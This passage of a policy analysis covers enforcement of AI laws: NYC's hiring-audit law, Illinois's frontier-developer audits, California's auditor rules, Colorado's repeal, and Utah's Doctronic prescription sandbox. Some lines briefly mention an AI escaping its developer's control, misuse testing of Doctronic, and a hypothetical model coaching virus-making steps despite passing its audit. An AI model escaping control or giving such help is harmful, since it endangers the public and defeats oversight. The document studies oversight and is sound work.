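The department had a formal workbook for investigating cases and an arrangement for technical help from the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, but its staff used neither when deciding whether a company had broken the law, according to DLA Piper. More money alone would not ensure that staff use these resources.

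#### Why so few people complained

The city relied mainly on complaints to find violations, and it received very few. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a blog post from an IT company, reports two complaints in two years. The post also says that the Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to 311, the city's helpline, and that only three reached the right place. DLA Piper likewise says that 75% of the calls were misrouted. According to Timko and Schmidt, one caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

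Better call handling would help, but the main problem is that applicants rarely know enough to complain. A rejected applicant would need to know that software was involved, that the employer relied on it heavily and that no proper audit existed. The notice is supposed to disclose the use of software, so an employer that illegally sends no notice is less likely to face a complaint, and those that ignore the law most completely may face the fewest.

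Vilda Vera Mayuga, then the department's commissioner, told the City Council in June 2025 that the department had not received a significant number of complaints and would keep to an "education-first approach". In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), she also said that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, and that the previous mayor's administration had given it no new resources for the law.

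This explanation for weak enforcement differs from crowding out. The city assigned enforcement to an agency that lacked the money and expertise for it, and there is little sign that the agency held back to protect AI companies. Mayuga spoke of balancing the needs of businesses against the rights of applicants, but the businesses this law regulates are employers in every industry.

### The city's reply and the changes in 2026

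The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. Timko and Schmidt report that the department fully accepted ten of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It promised to give clearer instructions for complaints, train staff, keep better records, review bias audits more closely and make more use of the city's technical experts.

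The department agreed to handle complaints better, but it declined to study why they were so rare, to create a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations that the Comptroller had found.

The department's power to act without a complaint is less clear. The Cornell study says that the law gives it no power to investigate on its own initiative, whereas the Comptroller's review says that the law allows proactive enforcement. Both can be partly right. Local Law 144 doesn't forbid officials to look for violations, and they need no special power to read public websites, but no clause in the law lets them inspect an employer's software.

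Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner under Mayor Zohran Mamdani in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, lists automated decisions among the department's priorities, and notes that the commissioner has subpoena power. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October that Levine's AI strategy stressed enforcing existing laws.

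The city has also passed *Local Law 25 of 2026*, which orders a study of how automated hiring tools and other algorithms affect employees. Gioino reported in *New York City writes bill to rein in AI* (2026) that city leaders want New York to be the "AI capital of the world". So far this ambition has not stopped the city from expanding its enforcement agency.

There is still no reliable public record of a fine under Local Law 144. The IT company claims in its blog post that the department issued the first penalties in late 2025, but it names no employer and gives no source.

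### Lessons for audits of AI developers

The frontier laws largely avoid the problem of employers exempting themselves. A regulator can check a developer's revenue and computing records much more easily than the weight a recruiter gives to a score. New York State's RAISE Act also provides for a public list of registered large developers, so outsiders could notice if one were missing. There are so few of these developers that a small expert office could read all their audits, which it could not do for every employer in New York City.

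Relying on complaints is also a weak way to enforce rules on frontier AI developers, and may be even weaker than it is for hiring software. Rejected applicants at least know they were rejected, but the public can't see what happens in an AI laboratory. Employees can, so whistleblower protection is more important for frontier developers. Regulators also need their own experts to read the audits. The city missed most of the potential problems in fairly short reports built around a simple formula, and an audit of a frontier model would be much harder to judge.

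There is no equivalent of the impact ratio for catastrophic risk. An auditor can count and compare the thousands of decisions a hiring tool can make in a year, but there is no similar record of AI catastrophes. An auditor of a frontier developer has to rely on tests and judgement, or check whether the company followed its own safety framework. New York City's rules give auditors a formula but still leave them to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out. Auditors in Illinois, whose frontier law requires outside audits, will face the same questions without a formula.

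Auditors should have easier access at a frontier developer in one respect, because the developer has its own model and records and can open them to an auditor if the law requires it. An employer that rents a hiring tool often can't show its auditor how the tool works.

Developers may also share employers' fear that an honest audit will help someone sue them. Sending the full audit to a regulator in confidence would reduce that fear, but the public would have to trust the regulator to act on it. Connecticut's law on hiring software, which takes effect in October 2027, uses another approach. It requires notices instead of bias audits, but courts may consider an employer's anti-bias testing when they decide a discrimination claim, according to *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). That gives employers a reason to test their tools, but courts will have to work out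 which tests deserve credit.

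## Illinois and the requirement for outside audits

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers. Earlier versions of the California and New York laws included this requirement, but the final versions do not. The Illinois bill, SB 315, passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 on May 21, 2026, and the House by 110 to 0 on May 27, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6.

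Apart from the audits, the act mostly combines the California and New York laws. Where they differ, Illinois generally chose the stronger version, as DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out. For example, it took the whistleblower protections from California and the higher fines for repeat violations from New York.

Most of the duties begin on January 1, 2027. The annual audits and the duty to publish and follow a frontier AI framework begin on January 1, 2028. A company that becomes a large frontier developer after that date has 90 days before the audit duty applies. The extra year makes little difference to the frameworks, because California already requires the same companies to publish them, but it means that nobody outside these companies has to check their compliance until 2028.

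### From hiring the auditor to publishing the report

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer chooses and pays its own auditor without needing state approval. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The act does not define "financial interest". Owning shares in the developer surely counts, but it is less clear whether a large consulting contract would.

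The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. The developer can make the auditor read them on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. These precautions make sense for documents that could help someone steal a model, but an auditor who can't take notes will struggle to check months of test records. "Materials" plainly covers documents and logs, but the act does not mention using the model or interviewing staff, so a developer might refuse both.

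The auditor judges whether the developer has complied with Section 10 of the act, which covers the framework, transparency reports, summaries of internal risks and misleading statements. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, meaning the arrangements that make sure staff follow the framework. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections, so the auditor does not have to check whether the developer told the state about every incident.

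Even this limited check could find serious problems. California, for example, accuses OpenAI of promising continuous monitoring but not carrying it out. If a framework made such a promise, an auditor could compare it with the monitoring logs.

In the final report, the auditor must state whether the developer "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. The auditor must also list the people who worked on the audit, their conflicts of interest and the methods they used. The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy, so it can't withhold a bad result the way some employers in New York City did with audits of their hiring software. But the act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first reports might not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

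State officials receive the redacted copy too. DLA Piper notes that no clause explicitly entitles them to the full report. Lawmakers seem to have expected officials to hold full copies sometimes, because the act exempts those copies from public records requests. The attorney general could probably obtain a full copy as evidence in a lawsuit, but may need the redacted parts to decide whether to sue.

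A bad report has no automatic consequences, so the developer does not have to follow the auditor's recommendations or delay a release. The attorney general can sue a developer for breaking its own framework, and the penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Skipping the audit carries the same penalties, so if a thorough audit costs more than $1 million, a developer could save money by skipping the first one. The act has no penalty for an auditor who signs a careless report.

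### How an unsafe model can pass

A compliance audit checks whether a developer followed its own framework, not whether its model is safe. For example, a developer might commit in its framework to ask each new model 200 questions about making dangerous viruses, and to add safeguards if the model gets more than 120 right. If a new model got 110 right, the company recorded the score, and a senior manager approved the release, the auditor would confirm that everyone had followed the framework and the company would pass.

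A separate team then gives the same model a search engine, a set of laboratory manuals and several hours to work. With these, the model guides an untrained person through steps that it got wrong in the company's test. The model fails the safety test, although the auditor made no mistake. The auditor only had to check that the company had run its own test, and that test was too weak.

The reverse is also possible. A company that skips a review its framework requires could get a bad audit report for a harmless model.

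When Pritzker signed the bill, Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped shape it, said a company can do everything in its framework and still end up with "a risky thing to have out in the world" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). He wants outside evaluators eventually to help judge when a model is ready for release.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) defends the narrower audit as a realistic start, because experts still disagree about how to measure safety. An auditor can already check whether a company ran a promised test, but there is no standard yet for deciding whether the test was good enough. Some companies' promises are too vague even for the narrower audit. The NYU center quotes one company's statement that it "may also solicit external expert input", which is impossible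 to break. Audits could make this worse by giving companies a reason to promise less, although a report that calls a framework impossible to check would embarrass the company.

Two proposals from June 2026 go further, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). A draft federal bill would have licensed auditors examine large developers twice a year and assess whether their frameworks are adequate. Anthropic proposed that outside evaluators get access to a developer's most capable models and publish any disagreement with the developer's own risk estimate. In the virus example, either approach would let the outsider object to the 200-question test.

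### Whether companies wrote the standard

Anthropic and OpenAI both supported SB 315, and Anthropic sent representatives to the signing. Each developer writes the framework that its auditor uses, so in one sense the companies write the standard they will have to meet. It is less clear that they wrote the audit requirement.

An earlier bill by Daniel Didech, who became SB 315's House sponsor, already included third-party audits of large frontier developers, according to the summary of the Illinois General Assembly's *HB4705*. In April 2026, OpenAI supported a separate Illinois bill to limit when people can sue AI developers over large-scale harm, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026).

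The changes in the bill's last weeks are better evidence. The table compares the final act with the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which the Senate sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, filed on May 11.

| Subject | Draft of May 11 | Act as signed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of audits | January 2027 | January 2028 | Looser |
| Failures the report must describe | Any that the auditor identifies | Material ones | Looser |
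| Full report, if the state asks for it | Redacted only where federal law requires | Redacted for trade secrets, security and other reasons | Looser |
| Limits on copying and note-taking | Not mentioned | Allowed | Looser |
| Auditor's expertise | No rule | Demonstrated competence | Stricter |
| Financial ties | No rule | No financial interests, and no fee that depends on the result | Stricter |
| Deadline for publishing the report | None | 30 days | Stricter |

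Four of these changes help developers and three make the audit more credible. This mix looks more like the result of a negotiation than a text that companies dictated, though there is no clear public record of who asked for which change. Some of the looser terms are easy to defend, such as the extra year, which gives auditors time to prepare. The redactions in the state's copy are harder to justify, because officials could have kept a full copy confidential.

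Much of the technology industry opposed the audits. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, complained that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, Dougherty reported. The NYU center reported that NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress called the requirement premature because there were no certified auditors or agreed methods. These objections are weaker against the audit Illinois chose than against a full safety test, because checking whether a company kept a specific promise takes less subjective judgement.

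Industrial goals seem to have had less influence in Illinois than in California. In February 2026 Edly-Allen introduced a version that combined safety duties with a plan for ILCompute, a public cloud computing service, according to the summary of the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026). The final act keeps the safety duties but leaves out ILCompute. None of the best-known frontier developers has its headquarters in Illinois, so the state risked less by going further than California. That fits the claim that industrial goals crowd out safety, but support from two leading developers also made the bill easier to pass.

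### The bar on city rules

Section 35 of the act reserves the regulation of "artificial intelligence frontier models" to the state, so Chicago cannot require its own audits of frontier developers or set a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

Davis Wright Tremaine reads the clause as stopping cities from regulating AI altogether, but the wording covers only frontier models. Chicago could probably still pass a law like New York City's on hiring software. A city rule on hiring tools built on a frontier model would be a harder case. The city could argue that it was regulating employers, while a company might reply that the rule in effect regulated the model.

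A single state audit means developers don't have to repeat the same work for several cities, and few cities could afford the necessary experts. However, no city can fill a gap in the state law, for instance by requiring an audit that also covers incident reports.

A developer may follow a federal standard instead of the Illinois act only if the state has designated that standard as equivalent. To qualify, the standard must require outside audits that are at least as strict as Illinois's or substantially equivalent to them. These conditions protect the act's audits from weaker federal rules, but Congress could still override the whole act.

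### Who could carry out the audits

Illinois does not limit the work to one profession. There are at least four kinds of candidate, and each has a weakness.

Evaluation groups, such as the nonprofit METR, test frontier models for dangerous abilities. They understand the technology best, but they are small, and testing a model is different from checking a company's records and management. A group that gets free computing power or model access from a developer would also have to determine whether that support counts as a financial interest.

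Accounting firms, by contrast, know how to collect evidence, document it and sign a report that others can rely on. The act calls for "generally accepted auditing standards", a term from financial auditing. Those standards don't define a good test for biological risk, so the firms would need to hire or contract with specialists, which the act allows. Large firms may also sell tax or consulting services to the companies they want to audit.

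Universities have technical experts who don't depend on audit fees. But some receive research money from AI companies, and many have endowments that own technology shares. Read literally, the act would stop a university that owns shares in Google's parent company from auditing Google.

The last group is verifiers that a state has officially recognised. California is creating a system for recognising verifiers, and Virginia has ordered a study of one, according to DLA Piper. Illinois does not require auditors to be recognised, but a developer could choose a recognised verifier to make its audit more credible.

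It is unclear how many qualified auditors exist. In a letter quoted by the California Assembly committee, four business groups that oppose audit rules called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent", without enough standards or resources. That description is too strong for AI in general, since auditors have already checked many hiring tools under New York City's law, but it is more accurate for frontier models. Illinois does not need many auditors, though, because very few companies meet both the computing and revenue thresholds, and a handful of good teams could audit them all.

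OpenAI raises a different doubt in *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, arguing that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems because no state can fully match its expertise, resources and access. This is a good argument when the tests involve dangerous weapons knowledge, some of which is secret, but it applies less to an audit of whether a company followed its own published rules.

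Developers can help reduce the uncertainty before 2028. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that developers consider a trial audit. A trial audit would also show auditors what access they need. The NYU center recommends that the Illinois emergency management agency publish non-binding guidance on what makes an audit adequate.

### California's two laws on auditors

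California, by contrast, regulated auditors before requiring developers to hire them. Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on September 9, 2026, and said that recent incidents had shown the need for safeguards, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

California's SB 813 creates a status called "independent verification organization" for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The state's Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria for this status and procedures for revoking it by January 1, 2028. According to the bill text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), nobody has to hire one of these organizations to develop or release AI. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, also calls the framework voluntary.

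Companies may have a reason to get an audit that meets a standard identified under the law. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, such an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer could therefore use a good audit in its defence, but would not be immune from liability.

An earlier, more ambitious version would have created a commission to write two levels of standards, one for legal compliance and one for safety well beyond it. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not know enough about every industry that uses AI. The final law has no commission and no state safety standards. Instead, the agency will consider existing standards, and each applicant will propose its own tests and methods. Like Illinois, California has thus left open how safe a model has to be.

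AB 1405 covers a wider group of auditors. The agency must open a public registry by January 1, 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may conduct a "covered AI audit". Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes this as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Members of the public will be able to report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the registry or refer a case to the attorney general. The Illinois act, by contrast, has no penalties for bad auditors.

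An auditor who checks a developer's controls in San Francisco for the Illinois act may well have to register in California too, because those controls are largely the same ones the developer needs for SB 53.

WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) lists California as the third state with a law of this kind, alongside Connecticut and Virginia, although Virginia's law only orders a study. California does require audits in one area, companion chatbots. A separate law, SB 1119, makes their operators undergo independent child safety audits, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026).

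OpenAI announced its support for both auditing bills on the day Newsom signed them, in Lehane's post *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. It also backed two other California bills, and said it had changed its mind about some of the four because of a recent jump in AI capabilities, according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the two auditing bills because national and international standards were still developing. The California Chamber of Commerce had earlier called AB 1405 "premature" for a similar reason, Citizen Portal reported. Business groups have opposed audits for lack of recognised auditors and a registry of auditors for lack of agreed standards. Each objection is reasonable alone, but accepting both would leave every state waiting for someone else to begin. Few firms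 will train specialists for audits that nobody has to buy, so the Illinois requirement may do more than California's registry to increase the supply of auditors.

Illinois audits begin on the same day as California's deadline for publishing its criteria, so few if any recognised verifiers are likely to be ready for the first round. The registry may not open until a year later, and it could be expensive. The agency estimated that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025).

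### Who pays the auditor

Illinois and California both let developers pay for their own audits. Illinois bans fees that depend on the result for all audits, while California bans them only for recognised verifiers. But an auditor who wants to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient. This pressure could be especially strong here, because an auditor with only three or four possible clients would find it hard to lose one. Illinois does not require developers to change auditors after a few years or explain why they replaced one.

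The prospect of a job at the audited company is another source of pressure on auditors. An earlier version of California's AB 1405 barred auditors from working for a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final law only stops them from seeking or accepting a job there while taking part in the audit, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The law also bars audits where a financial, business or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence, which is broader than the Illinois rule. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions can be exempt from some of these requirements, and California's accountancy board would investigate complaints about them.

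Longer gaps between jobs would make auditors more independent but also harder to find, because many people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. BABL AI, a specialist audit firm, supported AB 1405 and its independence criteria. Such firms have a commercial interest in audit rules, but they also stand to lose if careless competitors damage the profession's reputation.

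Anthropic's June proposal includes government or pooled funding for evaluators, so that no single developer controls their income. Publicly funded evaluators can still have conflicts of interest, since a Chinese city that funds a testing centre may also invest in the companies the centre tests. The Illinois act already charges large developers for the cost of running the system. Lawmakers could extend those fees to create a pooled fund for the audits and let the state choose the auditors.

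## Colorado's AI law and the sandboxes of Texas and Utah

Colorado passed a broad AI law two years before Illinois, but repealed it before any company had to obey it. Texas and Utah imposed lighter duties and created regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test AI products while the state relaxes some of its rules. These laws mostly concern everyday uses of AI, such as deciding who gets a loan, a job or a prescription, rather than catastrophic risk.

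### What Colorado required in 2024

Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado AI Act in May 2024. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* calls it the first comprehensive state law on "high-risk" AI systems. These were systems that made, or were a substantial factor in, important decisions about people in areas such as lending, employment, housing, insurance and healthcare.

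The act mainly required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, including unlawful unequal effects that nobody intended. A bank that used AI to screen loan applicants would have had to run a risk-management programme, assess the system's impact every year, explain refusals and usually let refused applicants appeal to a person. The developer would have had to tell the bank about the system's known risks. Either company would have had to inform the attorney general if it found that the system had caused discrimination.

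In his signing statement, Polis worried about the act's effect on the state's technology industry, objected that it regulated results regardless of intent, and asked lawmakers to improve it before it took effect. Federal employment law already lets workers challenge practices that have unjustified unequal effects, whatever the intent, but Colorado's act also required companies to look for such effects in advance.

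Industry critics complained about the act's broad scope, the burden on Colorado businesses that adopt AI and uncertainty about how to comply, according to Byte Back (2026). The concern about scope was reasonable, since the act's duties applied to employers, banks and landlords as well as technology companies. Critics also predicted lost jobs and higher costs, but the act never took effect, so nobody could test those predictions.

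### The delay, the lawsuit and the repeal

The act was due to take effect in February 2026, but in an August 2025 special session lawmakers postponed it to June 30, 2026.

On April 9, 2026, xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot, sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, in federal court over the state's AI act, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reports that xAI argued the act was unconstitutional because it violated free speech, regulated companies outside Colorado, was too vague and denied equal protection.

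In its complaint, quoted in Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act* (2026), xAI argued that Colorado's real aim was to make AI systems reflect the state's own opinions. That argument fits a chatbot that discusses politics and history better than a program that scores loan applications.

The Justice Department joined the case as part of a wider federal campaign against state AI laws. It argued that Colorado's law required companies to prevent unintended disparities by race and sex but exempted some discrimination meant to advance diversity.

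Weiser said he would not enforce the original act that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. On May 14, Polis signed SB 26-189, which repealed and replaced the 2024 act, so the earlier law "will not take effect" (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The replacement starts on January 1, 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that xAI's case could delay it.

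The lawsuit probably added pressure to revise the act, but lawmakers had been trying to do so since 2024, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. Robert Rodriguez, a sponsor of the old law, also sponsored the new one. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the changes to a bipartisan committee formed amid concerns about overregulation.

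### Which duties survive

The new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people. It keeps most of the earlier law's duties to inform people but few of those to prevent harm.

| Duty | 2024 act | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Yes | No |
| Run a risk-management programme | Yes | No |
| Assess the system's impact | Yes | No |
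| Tell people about the use of the technology | Yes | Yes |
| Provide documentation and keep records | Yes | Yes |
| Offer human review | Yes | Yes |

DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the law no longer includes the first duty. Companies therefore no longer have to check in advance for discrimination under this law, but other laws still prohibit them from using AI to discriminate.

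If a lender's program rejects an applicant because it recorded her income wrongly, a human reviewer can correct the error. But a reviewer who sees one file at a time may never notice that the program rejects women twice as often as equally qualified men. An impact assessment could have revealed that pattern, as New York City's bias audits can by comparing selection rates between groups.

Colorado, which repealed and replaced its AI act, is stronger evidence of crowding out than California, where lawmakers narrowed a safety law but still put it into force. Both a serious legal challenge and concern about business costs contributed to Colorado's repeal. The attorney general must still write rules on the new law's disclosures by January 1, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*.

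### How Texas enforces its law

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on January 1, 2026. An early version resembled Colorado's 2024 act, but the final law mainly bans a short list of intentional misuses, such as developing AI to encourage suicide or to discriminate unlawfully. Under the law, an unequal effect alone does not prove intent to discriminate, so Texas largely adopted the approach Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, had wanted.

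Only the attorney general can enforce the act. Penalties range from $10,000 to $200,000 per violation and can build up daily, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*. Before suing, the attorney general must notify the company and give it 60 days to correct the violation. The company avoids a lawsuit if it fixes the problem, documents the fix and changes its internal policies to prevent a repeat.

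This works well for violations such as a missing notice, which a company can add in an afternoon, but not for a chatbot that has already encouraged someone to hurt himself. The law partly addresses this problem by reserving penalties of $80,000 or more for violations that a court finds impossible to correct.

Companies also have a defence if they find a violation themselves, for example by deliberately trying to make a system misbehave, so they have a reason to look for problems.

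### How the two sandboxes work

The table combines the Texas statute with Utah's general rules and its agreement with Doctronic, a health technology company.

| | Texas | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Describe the system, its benefits and risks, and a plan to reduce harm | Propose a product and a detailed safety plan |
| Approval | Department of Information Resources and any agency whose rules are involved | Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the agency that regulates the activity |
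| Rules relaxed | Licensing, registration and other state rules waived for the test | Only those listed in the agreement |
| Limits on users | A "limited basis", with no fixed number | Set by each agreement |
| Time | Up to 36 months, with possible extensions | One to three years |
| Reporting | Every quarter | Every month for Doctronic |
| Removal | Possible if the test endangers the public or breaks federal law | At any time and for any reason for Doctronic |

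According to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), Texas may not punish a sandbox participant for breaking a rule the state has waived. The act's own bans still apply. Utah's AI office cannot relax a rule by itself, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The head of the relevant agency must agree, which gives officials who know the field a veto.

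Texas has published no clear count of private participants. The Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* requires the department to create the sandbox in consultation with a new AI council, and Government Technology reported in 2026 that appointments to the council were still pending. Texas has a separate sandbox for government bodies, so the state's announcements about sandbox tests may not involve private companies.

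Utah has no readily available official total either, but news and legal reports name at least six companies. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* lists ElizaChat (which makes a mental health app for teenagers), Dentacor (which helps diagnose dental conditions) and Doctronic. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) adds Legion, Nolla and August AI. The office must report participation and findings to legislators before November 30 each year, according to the Utah Legislature.

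### The Doctronic agreement

Doctronic wanted its AI to renew routine prescriptions, which only licensed professionals may normally do. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) still has "draft" in its title, but the parties signed it on October 23 and 24, 2025. The service opened in January 2026.

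Under the agreement, the state's licensing division will not take action against Doctronic for letting AI authorise renewals, or discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber. Doctronic does not have to keep the medical records that online healthcare providers must normally give patients. Privacy and cybersecurity laws still apply, and injured patients can still sue.

For example, a patient whose blood pressure prescription has run out proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle, and the system checks a prescription database for a more recent dose. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, changes in her health and whether she has had the right laboratory tests. If her answers fit the guidelines, it sends her pharmacy a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days for a $4 fee. Otherwise a doctor takes over. She or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor at any point.

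The system may renew only about 190 medicines. It cannot handle controlled substances, start a new medicine or change a dose. The agreement does not cap the total number of patients, but it reduces human review in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor checks each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000, a doctor checks each one afterwards.
3. After that, doctors check 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

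Later accounts describe a stricter first phase. Mondaq's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports 250 reviews for each class of drug, not 250 patients in all. The agreement's medicine list has at least nine classes, so that could mean 2,250 reviews or more. The article describes a looser second phase, in which doctors check only about 10% of renewals. The office's director can amend the plan in writing, which may explain the differences.

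Doctronic must send the state monthly figures on approvals, refusals and how often doctors agreed with the AI. It must also report complaints and any harm it learns about. If it breaks the terms and cannot offer an adequate plan to fix the problem, the agreement ends and normal enforcement resumes.

The pilot's original 12 months ended in October 2026. It was still running in December, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), so Doctronic presumably received the one extension the agreement allows.

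### The first results

In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed 91% of the time. When the first doctor had doubts, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one doctor approved the renewal in 97% of cases, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

The 97% figure is less reassuring than it seems because the second doctor reviewed only the renewals the first had questioned, which could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. The doctors also worked with Doctronic. At these rates, 1,000 requests would lead to 720 recommended renewals, including about 22 that neither doctor would approve.

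Doctors also considered 31% of the AI's refusals unnecessary, and a founder of Doctronic said the company could adjust the system to approve more requests. That might help patients, but the earlier agreement rates would then be weaker evidence about the system they were using.

Newer results are worse. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) summarises an investigation that found the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests from January to September. In 13 of the renewals that doctors reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI and raised safety concerns. It is unclear how these figures fit with the earlier 72%. Some patients may have given up or asked for an excluded medicine before the AI made a recommendation.

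Doctronic says there have been no adverse events. Even if none of 600 renewals caused serious harm, the true rate of such harm could be as high as about one in 200, by a standard statistical estimate. The state has asked ten volunteer clinicians to review the company's results.

### What the pilot tests

The pilot mainly tests whether a licensing system built for people can accommodate software. It also checks for consumer harm, but not very thoroughly. Doctronic only has to report the harm it knows about, and a patient who has a bad reaction may see her usual doctor and never tell the company.

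The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that outside testers found possible weaknesses when someone deliberately tried to misuse the system. The office concluded that the safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely. The tests covered one narrow product, so they show little about whether the underlying AI could help someone make a weapon or escape its developer's control.

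The American College of Physicians (ACP) objected that a system's agreement with doctors does not by itself show that it is safe to use alone. A doctor who sees only what the AI collected can miss the same problems it did. For example, a thyroid medicine on the list requires blood tests, and researchers quoted by Nonalgorithmic found no public evidence that the system could see patients' laboratory results.

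### Learning about AI or attracting business

Supporters of the sandbox argue that regulators cannot learn how patients use an AI prescriber while the law forbids one. Regulators cannot tell from old medical files whether people understand the AI's questions, answer them honestly or ask for a human doctor. Utah's agreement also requires an application and regular reports, and it lets an office stop the trial. Shenzhen's trial rule has none of these provisions.

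The pilot has raised questions that officials might otherwise have overlooked. In its *Policy Memorandum* of May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to require Doctronic to get access to patients' existing health records. In October the state announced new pilots in areas such as acne care, this time with outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Using outside evaluators addresses a clear weakness of the first pilot, which relied on Doctronic's own doctors to judge the company's product.

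But Utah could have learned much of this without relaxing so many rules. Seven months into the pilot, doctors were still approving every renewal, so the early evidence came from a service that worked much like a doctor's assistant. A clinical trial with a comparison group would also give better evidence of whether patients benefit. Doctronic must log the AI's decisions, but its exemption from keeping medical records is still hard to justify as a way of learning, because those records help investigators trace harm.

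The way Utah launched the pilot also gives critics reason to be suspicious. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only afterwards, and 11 of its 14 members called on the state to suspend the service. Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that none of the five AI specialists overseeing the pilot was a doctor. The state kept the pilot going but later set up a working group with the medical board.

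Utah openly wants to attract companies. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* describes the sandbox as "designed to clear regulatory hurdles". Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that they chose Utah partly for its "technology-friendly" approach. Similar ideas may spread through model bills such as the *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) from the Cicero Institute, an advocacy group, which promises to "give investors the certainty they need to deploy capital here".

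A draft law that Utah's AI office published on November 24, 2026 is the better evidence that the state is also learning. Under the draft, as Nonalgorithmic explains, AI that treats patients or prescribes without a clinician's meaningful review could operate only inside the sandbox. Checking only a sample of decisions, or checking them after they have reached the patient, would not count as meaningful review. The second and third phases of Doctronic's plan would not meet that standard.

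The draft would also let patients sue whoever controls such a system as they could sue a healthcare provider, and it would bar sandbox agreements from waiving malpractice liability. That could matter to Doctronic's patients, because the company's terms cap damages and require individual arbitration, even though the state's agreement preserves patients' legal remedies.

Legislators are due to consider the draft in 2027. Doctronic's agreement must end by October of that year. If the draft passes, the company would after that need either a new agreement or a doctor to review every prescription renewal.

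## How national governments limit local rules

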